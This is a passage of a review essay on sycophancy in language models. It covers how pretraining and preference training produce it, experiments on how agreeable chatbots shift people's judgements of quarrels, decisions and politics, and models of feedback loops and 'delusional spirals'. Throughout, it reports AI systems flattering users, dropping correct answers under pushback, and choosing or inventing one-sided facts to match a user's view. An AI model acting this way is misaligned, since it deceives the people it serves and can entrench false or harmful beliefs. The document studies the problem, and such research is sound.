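For the first version, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much of this lead the user's claim removed. An answer changes only if the claim removes the whole lead. A claim that removes 1.5 points changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not of a model with a lead of 3, although it shifts both equally. Later training made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger, so the models switched less often even though they gave the user's claim no less weight.

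Every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt. The base models also gave more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training mostly preserved that order. But when the user just said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models with measurable replies usually kept their answer. Every later checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. Tülu 3 gave in most often after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced this. OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of OLMo 3, gave in more often after each stage of training.

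Other researchers found that base models yielded more often. In Yang and colleagues' test of factual answers, base models abandoned a correct answer in 59–78% of cases, though the user's objections could include arguments and citations. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) supplied the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same position. Across 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development, they found that most models yielded to users before fine-tuning began. In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply during pretraining, when the developers added data that contained instructions.

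Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model yields on. One concerned a person who had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. After a neutral remark, the released model Hermes-3 dropped its assigned verdict 12% of the time. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it did so 94% of the time. Later training only modestly raised or lowered how much models yielded on average, but it largely determined which questions they yielded on. Models built from the same base model yielded on different questions, so an auditor who has found one model's weak spots can't assume that another model with the same base shares them.

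This may help reconcile Yang and colleagues' results with the formula. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards are higher for agreement on some prompts and for correction on others. Preference training could then make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, and the average over many questions would hardly change. Huang and Cai did not measure rewards, so this remains a conjecture.

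### Sycophancy without anyone's approval

Preference training sometimes raises average sycophancy a lot. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) counted how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer to a factual question after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). The same stage added only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' test of factual answers, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

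The training data contained almost no visible sycophancy. The preferred replies agreed with the user about as rarely as the rejected ones, and when only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was usually the rejected one. Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that had written the replies. In half of the data, a large model had written all the preferred replies and a small model all the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. DPO taught OLMo 3 to become more like the large model and less like the small one, including in its tendency to give in to objections, which the replies themselves did not show.

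The researchers confirmed this by training on the same kind of pairs with the small model's replies labeled as preferred, which lowered the rate to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples from the original data did not help, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. In Tülu 3, whose preferred replies came from a varied pool of models, the rate fell slightly during preference training.

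So preference training can cause sycophancy even when no person has rewarded flattery. Better human raters would not have prevented the rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3, because the developers assumed the larger model's replies were better.

Human preferences only weakly support the usual story. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices and found that people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In two of the collections, the replies in most pairs were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. These choices do not suggest that people generally want flattery, but the researchers did not train a model on them, and the formula shows that training can turn a modest preference into a large change.

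Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the risk. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models could avoid the biases of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For supportiveness, it told the judge to reward replies that "validate their views", and for social harmony, to favour replies that avoided corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 others that promoted the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%, a gap that had grown steadily during training.

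A three-point difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce a difference. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a company with good intentions could write "be supportive" into its instructions and end up rewarding the chatbot for telling the woman she was right.

A model can become more agreeable with a particular user even after it stops training on feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points, though the increase varied widely, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Past conversations about a person's life also raised inappropriate agreement somewhat, even when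 they were another person's.

The models were also more agreeable with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from these users, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. If the woman writes that she is sick of people defending her brother, the chatbot is less likely to ask for his side.

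## Does agreeable AI feedback distort people's judgement?

If a chatbot tells a woman that she was right about her brother, she may believe it and decide not to ring him. Or she may discount it because she knows chatbots tend to be agreeable. Two large studies from 2026 found different effects. In one, people who received agreeable replies became surer that they had behaved well and less inclined to reconcile. In the other, people who consulted an agreeable chatbot moved away from the choice they had been favouring.

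### Verdicts on quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers collected about 3,000 requests for personal advice that professional columnists or Reddit users had already answered, and gave them to the models. The comparison counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which for the typical model was 885 of 3,027. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes most of the methods, reports the same pattern when the other replies are included.

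The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had ruled against the writer, so the human rate of clearing the writer is 0% by design. The models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts, but this figure doesn't distinguish flattery from poor judgement of conflicts.

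The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Some read GPT-4o's original reply, which took the writer's side, and others read a rewritten reply that said the writer was in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

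Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how far the ratings of people with the agreeable chatbot differed from those of people with the critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
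| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

These are large effects for a single exchange. In the imagined conflict, the figures imply that people's average sense of being right was about 3.3 with the critical reply and 5.3 with the agreeable one, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. The effects varied little with people's personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it, or with whether the reply's style was warm or machine-like. The published version adds another experiment with imagined conflicts, for a total of 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that telling people the reply came from an AI did not protect them either.

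The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be why it made people less willing to apologise. In the woman's case, a reply with no question about what her brother said would leave her thinking only about her own grievance.

It is harder to say whether the agreeable chatbot distorted anyone's judgement. Reddit's readers had found the writer in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers deliberately kept ambiguous. The critical chatbot told participants they were wrong whatever they said, so the agreeable one would have been more accurate for anyone who had behaved well. The live experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict can influence people's judgement, but not which chatbot distorted it more.

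Another objection, raised by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, is that top-rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they flatter too. If the woman's best friend would also have taken her side, the chatbot did no worse than the friend. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes both the letter and the researchers' reply.

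Cheng and colleagues replied that people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral observer, so no single human baseline fits perfectly. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users commonly expect an outside view, and their findings held with online workers' judgements instead. They left open whether people close to the user would be more or less agreeable than strangers. Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other.

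### Thirty decisions and a control group

Both groups in those experiments used a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) added a group without one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn at random from 30 tasks that other economists had assembled for an earlier study. Borrowing the tasks kept them from picking ones that would favour a particular result. The tasks, most of which paid real money, included estimating a tax bill and dividing money between a savings account and a share fund.

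In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, with a 10% risk that it would be lost. After reading the instructions, each participant said whether they were leaning towards sending little or a substantial amount. They then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary consumer products, while the other had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Every participant experienced all three conditions across the ten tasks.

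The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it was more inclined to agree than disagree and to flatter than criticise. If people took its arguments at face value, those leaning towards a high number should have gone higher and those leaning towards a low number lower.

Instead, the two groups moved closer together after chatting with the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the groups' average choices in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices vary within a task. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. After the chat, people leaning high chose 0.11 lower on average and people leaning low chose 0.10 higher, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about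 the same as without a chat.

Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push the groups apart. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that it would bring them together and that extra sycophancy would weaken this effect. However, they had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them more alert to the danger.

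The 0.22 figure probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option picks it, anything that makes choices more random will bring the groups' averages closer together, even if nobody has learned anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about the better option, the estimate fell to 0.13. Still, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten of them. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

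People can also converge by following the same bad advice, so convergence doesn't show that their judgement has improved. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. On the other tasks, the main sign of improvement is that people felt more confident that they had chosen well. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as evidence that the chatbot gave people useful information, but Cheng and colleagues treat people's greater conviction that they were right as a harm. Confidence alone doesn't show whether someone has been informed or flattered. On questions of value, such as how much to give a stranger, it isn't obvious that people should converge.

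### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had also left that group out, they would have seen only that people's choices were 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more sycophantic chat than after the less sycophantic one, and might have concluded that AI sycophancy drives people to extremes. Both studies found that more sycophancy moves people towards the positions they already held. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's study can show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot, and its result applies only to the 30 tasks it used.

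The chatbot could contribute information in those tasks because it received a description of the decision. For example, it could point out that a tax rate applied to only part of someone's income. Choices converged more when it stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. These are correlations within the experiment, so other features of the conversations could explain them. Still, they suggest that a sycophantic reply can be useful if it includes enough information along with the praise.

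The chatbot can add much less about a quarrel, because it has only the woman's account. It could suggest how her brother might see things, but the agreeable chatbot in the other study did less of this. Such a chatbot would mostly be giving her its verdict on the quarrel.

The woman also has more at stake than someone estimating a tax bill, because admitting fault would change how she sees herself. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers, and nobody had a past argument to defend. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or a conflict between groups is involved. It may also do harm in tasks that require looking for counterexamples. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) for evidence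 that AI may strengthen confirmation bias when people try to discover a hidden rule.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise immediately after a chatbot told them they had either done nothing wrong or behaved badly. Someone who rejects the idea in a questionnaire might still apologise the next day. Conlon and Schwardmann observed actual choices, usually with money at stake, but the sums were only a few dollars. Neither study tracked whether participants later made up with a relative or changed how they managed their savings.

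### Seeing through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for flattery. They describe a mathematical model in which users who know how sycophantic a chatbot is can work out what its replies really indicate.

Suppose that option A is better than option B. One group of users leans towards A and another towards B, each with 60% confidence. A chatbot supports everyone who is right and half of those who are wrong. A user who knows this becomes more confident when the chatbot supports her, but only up to a point:

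0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the AI objects, a person can be certain that she was wrong, because it never objects to people who are right. Everyone leaning towards A hears support and ends up 75% confident in A. Half of those leaning towards B hear support and end up 25% confident in A, while the other half hear an objection and become certain of A. On average, people who leaned towards B end up 62.5% confident in A.

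| | Confidence in A among users leaning towards A | Confidence in A among users leaning towards B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Users know how much the chatbot flatters | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Users believe it is always candid | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| It starts supporting 60% of mistaken users, and nobody notices | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

The same chatbot moves the groups closer together if users know its tendencies, but further apart if they take what it says at face value. An increase in flattery that users don't notice can cancel the benefit, much as the extra-sycophantic chatbot did in the experiment.

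Users who make this allowance are still influenced by praise. People in the second group who hear support become more confident in the wrong option, even though they know exactly how often the chatbot flatters. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers behind the *Science* paper, similarly told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise the flattery. Knowing about flattery can keep users from erring in one direction on average, but they can still be wrong in a particular conversation.

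Some evidence suggests that experience with AI helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI tools at least once a week converged more than other participants, perhaps because they had learned to discount the praise. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

People seem worse at making this allowance in conversations about conflicts. Participants in the preprint's experiments called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" and "free from bias" about as often as they did the critical one. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, sycophancy had a worse effect on people who thought the AI more objective, according to the researchers' reply to Meng. The model predicts this for users who don't expect flattery. This makes the problem one of sovereignty as well as fidelity, because the woman cannot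 discount or contest a bias she takes for neutrality.

Learning how much to discount the chatbot's feedback would be difficult for her in any case. She may later find out whether it was right about her estimate of a tax bill, but after a quarrel she may never learn what would have happened if she had apologised.

### Political opinions

On political questions, a chatbot can present only the facts the user will like. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

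They traced these effects to the one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicted choices better than flattery did. A chatbot could therefore be misleading without being especially pleasant, or the reverse. A dry list of every time the brother was late might harden the woman's opinion more than a warm "that sounds exhausting".

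Again, the strength of the sycophancy matters. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, and that the shifts came from models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite. The results are a warning about what a company or political group could do with a chatbot, but weaker evidence of how people's usual chatbots affect their politics.

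### The accuracy-approval gap

In an experiment from November 2026, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, while remaining respectful. Of the two sycophantic versions, one had to be mildly agreeable and the other strongly agreeable. The ordinary version had no instructions about its manner.

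All four versions had about the same general knowledge, each answering 53% to 54% of questions correctly on a test without pressure from a user. On another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 82% correct answers, the ordinary one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to use one of these versions to discuss three proposals: stricter content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People rated the objective chatbot lowest for respect and satisfaction. On five-point scales, it scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch between reliability and popularity the accuracy-approval gap.

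A developer who chose between these versions by user ratings would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure. This does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree. The instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its independence.

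The effects on people's opinions were modest. Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the chatbot. After talking to the objective version, they moved towards disagreeing with the proposals. It may have exposed weak arguments, but all three proposals called for change, so a chatbot that looks for problems would tend to push people towards disagreement whether or not the proposals were good.

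People also lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. However, the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined. The strongly sycophantic version also reduced people's confidence more often than the ordinary one did, in 9.7% of discussions, so people did not simply doubt themselves more when the feedback was more candid.

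In a second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, while those who used the mildly sycophantic version added about seven. An AI grader that did not know which version they had used scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points overall after revision, and the final scores did not differ significantly between versions.

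The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. A customer who has received the wrong headphones needs to say so politely, and even a flattering assistant can point out a missing order number. But for these emails, using the objective version instead of the ordinary one probably lowered the final score by at most 0.13 points or raised it by at most 0.18. The experiment cannot show how much any of the feedback helped, because nobody revised a draft without feedback.

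### Do people want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people prefer sycophantic AI. In both experiments in their preprint, participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and morality. Rathje and colleagues likewise describe a preference for sycophantic chatbots. Another attraction, according to the title of a PsyPost article, is that "sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average."

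Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the ordinary chatbot over the extra-sycophantic one. Participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on scales from 1 to 5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a choice with real consequences because the researchers honored it for a small share of participants. The differences are tiny, but none suggests that people wanted more flattery.

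The findings fit together better once the alternatives are clear:

| Study | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Says the user was wrong | Says the user was right | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Ordinary | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
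| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Extra-sycophantic | Less agreeable, slightly |

People seem to like an agreeable chatbot more than a critical one, but the appeal levels off once a chatbot is about as agreeable as ordinary ones already are. To see how agreeable ordinary chatbots are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024.

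"Sycophancy" also covers several behaviours that people judge differently. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a chatbot and another person and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. People tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, but had mixed reactions to uncritically agreeable ones.

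People may have liked Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot slightly less because the extra instructions mainly made it more obsequious. The agreeable chatbot in the quarrel experiments told users they had behaved well, which is more attractive. But Rehani and colleagues' participants were reading other people's conversations, and flattery may be easier to spot when someone else receives it.

They also found that the more sycophantic a chatbot seemed, the more empathetic it seemed. Meng's letter raised the same difficulty, that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less caring and lose users. In the quarrel experiments, a warmer style did not change the effect on people's judgement of the conflict, which suggests that a company could in principle keep a chatbot warm but stop it automatically siding with the user. However, people rated Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot the least respectful of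 the four, even though it had been told to be respectful.

Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that market forces are not pushing towards more of it. Both can be right, because a company might lose approval by making its chatbot much more critical and gain none by making it more flattering. Its safest commercial choice would then be to leave the chatbot about as agreeable as it is. But users in OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update seemed to like the more flattering version, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

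The people who matter most here may also differ from the average. Someone who badly wants to hear that a relative is at fault may value flattery far more than the typical participant in an experiment about taxes and savings. A chatbot could learn to flatter only that person, much as Williams and colleagues' model singled out vulnerable simulated users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were less interested in consulting AI about moral decisions than about other decisions, and most interested when there was a correct answer. But they were choosing between tasks that the researchers had set, so their choices may not reflect whom people turn to after a family argument.

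All of these preferences come from people who had just read a reply or chatted for a few minutes, before they could see how the advice turned out. Studying a longer period, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that sycophantic chatbots can change how people approach their closest relationships.

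## How do small distortions grow over repeated exchanges?

If a chatbot takes the woman's side once, she may describe her brother a little more harshly the next time she asks for advice. The chatbot then has a more one-sided story to agree with, and its reply may harden her view further. A single chat can shift people's judgement, and over repeated chats each shift becomes the starting point for the next. The same can happen across a population when a model trained on people's biased answers influences other people.

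### Once around the loop

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a small bias as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. They showed 50 participants 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. This slight bias had mostly faded after the first quarter of the task.

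The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again sadder. The classifier answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time, so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15.

The bias seems to have grown because the answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If a classifier can't find a pattern in its training answers, it can still match most of them by always giving the more common one.

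Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with the biased classifier. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change their mind. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone beforehand. This rose to 56.3% with the classifier, a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.44% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the classifier's answer to the same set, so people had picked up its bias rather than just copying its answers.

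In a parallel chain, fifty people took the classifier's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. The people who later worked with their answers did not become more biased.

To find out whether the source of the answers or people's beliefs about it made the difference, Glickman and Sharot also misled some participants about their partner. The table shows how often participants chose "more sad" in the first and last blocks:

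| | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the classifier | 50.7% → 61.4% | 50.5% → 55.3% |
| Answers from people | 49.0% → 54.6% | No significant change |

Both what the partner was and what people believed it was mattered. When people disagreed with their partner, they changed their answer 32% of the time if the partner was a person they took for an AI, but only 17% of the time if it was an AI they took for a person.

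In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with the help of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. With the biased one, their own tendency to overestimate rose from 0.62 points to 2.66. This was a small part of the algorithm's bias, but people had used it for 30 rounds. In a follow-up with five times as many rounds, another group's bias averaged 5.03 points.

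People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence.

The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. People asked to pick the likely financial manager from six photographs chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. The share hardly changed in a group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

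However, the loop ran only once, because nobody trained a second classifier on the answers of the people who had worked with the first. Those answers were more biased than the original ones, so a second classifier might well have been more biased still. But people working alone lost their bias with practice, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the bias lasts after people stop working with the AI. In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. They cite evidence that many biases are stronger in newer models, but this does not establish that people's altered decisions are the reason.

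### Evidence that fits the question

A chatbot can also make people more confident in a mistake by choosing examples that match what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* compares a chatbot that draws its examples from the world with one that gives the kind of examples you would expect if the user's hypothesis were true.

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that a diet works. When a chatbot asks their opinion, 70 say it works and 30 say it doesn't. If the diet works, 80% of the people who try it will report success, and if it doesn't, 20% will. The chatbot ignores the real reports and makes one up for each user as if their opinion were correct, so the 70 have an 80% chance of hearing about a success and the 30 have a 20% chance.

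On average, 62 people hear about a success and 38 about a failure. If they assume the report was chosen at random, the 62 become 90% confident in the diet (0.56/0.62) and the 38 become 37% confident (0.14/0.38). The average across all 100 is still 70%, whether or not the diet works, because the conversation contained no information about the real diet. But if the exchange continues, about 70 people will become almost certain that the diet works and about 30 almost certain that it doesn't.

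Nobody in this example is biased or reasons badly. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them a second set and later a third, and they guessed and rated again after each one.

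Many people guess that the numbers go up by two. One version of the chatbot had instructions to confirm the participant's guess with a set such as 8-10-12, and another to contradict it with a set that still followed the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third took random sets of even numbers from a list, and a fourth had no instructions about which sets to choose.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
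|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

More than nine in ten people in the last two groups failed to find the rule, yet both groups became more confident on average. People who saw random examples lost most of their confidence but found the rule five times as often as people with the ordinary chatbot.

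Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The contradicting chatbot did not lead to significantly more discoveries than the confirming one, and its advantage over the ordinary chatbot was barely significant. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. But losing 16% of a group could not raise its success rate from 6% to 30%.

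In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which examples to give. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share among those who used the ordinary chatbot. The researchers did not report a test of this difference, but there is no sign that praise made people less likely to find the rule. This fits the earlier evidence that one-sided information affects people's conclusions more than flattery does.

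The ordinary chatbot's examples were not false, and they may not have reflected a tendency to please. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for verification, or continued the pattern in the conversation. The task was abstract and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the result may not apply to a family quarrel.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

In the number task, people had only three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. One round goes like this:

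1. The user states an opinion, with a probability that matches her confidence. At the start she is undecided, so she is equally likely to call vaccines safe or dangerous. Suppose she calls them dangerous.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which is either reassuring or alarming. The chance that a fact is alarming is 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot passes on one fact. If it is impartial, it picks one at random. If it is sycophantic, it gives her an alarming one, and makes one up if necessary.
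4. The user updates her belief. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so an alarming fact raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%.

In the next round, she has a 60% chance of stating the false belief again. A second alarming fact would raise her confidence to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral because someone that confident might cancel a vaccination.

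Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that a user became convinced of something false was below 1%. With one that was always sycophantic, this happened in half of the conversations. The other half of the users became convinced of the truth, but only because their early opinions happened to be right. The diet example works the same way with a starting belief of 70%. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, these spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion.

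Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which of the two facts it has drawn to share. If the user calls vaccines dangerous, it can share an alarming fact unless both are reassuring, so the chance that she hears one is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If she calls them safe, she hears an alarming fact only when both are alarming, and the chance of that is 0.4², or 16%.

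While she is undecided, the two rates average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if she is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she will hear an alarming fact about 54% of the time (0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 16%). Once she is more than about 71% sure, the true facts tend to lead her further from the truth instead of back to it. An undecided user passes that point after hearing three more alarming facts than reassuring ones.

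### Why a warning is not enough

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often it is. She estimates this during the conversation from how closely its replies follow her opinions.

Suppose she knows that half of the replies are sycophantic. After she has called vaccines dangerous, she would expect an alarming reply 80% of the time if they were dangerous and 70% of the time if they were safe. Such a reply therefore raises her confidence from 50% to only 53%, instead of 60%. A reassuring reply would change her confidence more, lowering it to 40%, because only an impartial choice could have produced it.

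She is right to give the alarming reply some weight, because it may have been impartial. Ignoring everything the chatbot told her would keep her from being misled, but also from learning anything. In a few conversations, the impartial replies happen to be mostly alarming, and the sycophantic ones add to them before she has worked out how much to discount what the chatbot says.

Spirals were much rarer among informed users, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. From 60% upwards, they became less common again because such heavy agreement is easy to detect. A chatbot that could use only true facts misled informed users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because users are less likely to notice that facts have been selected than that they have been made up.

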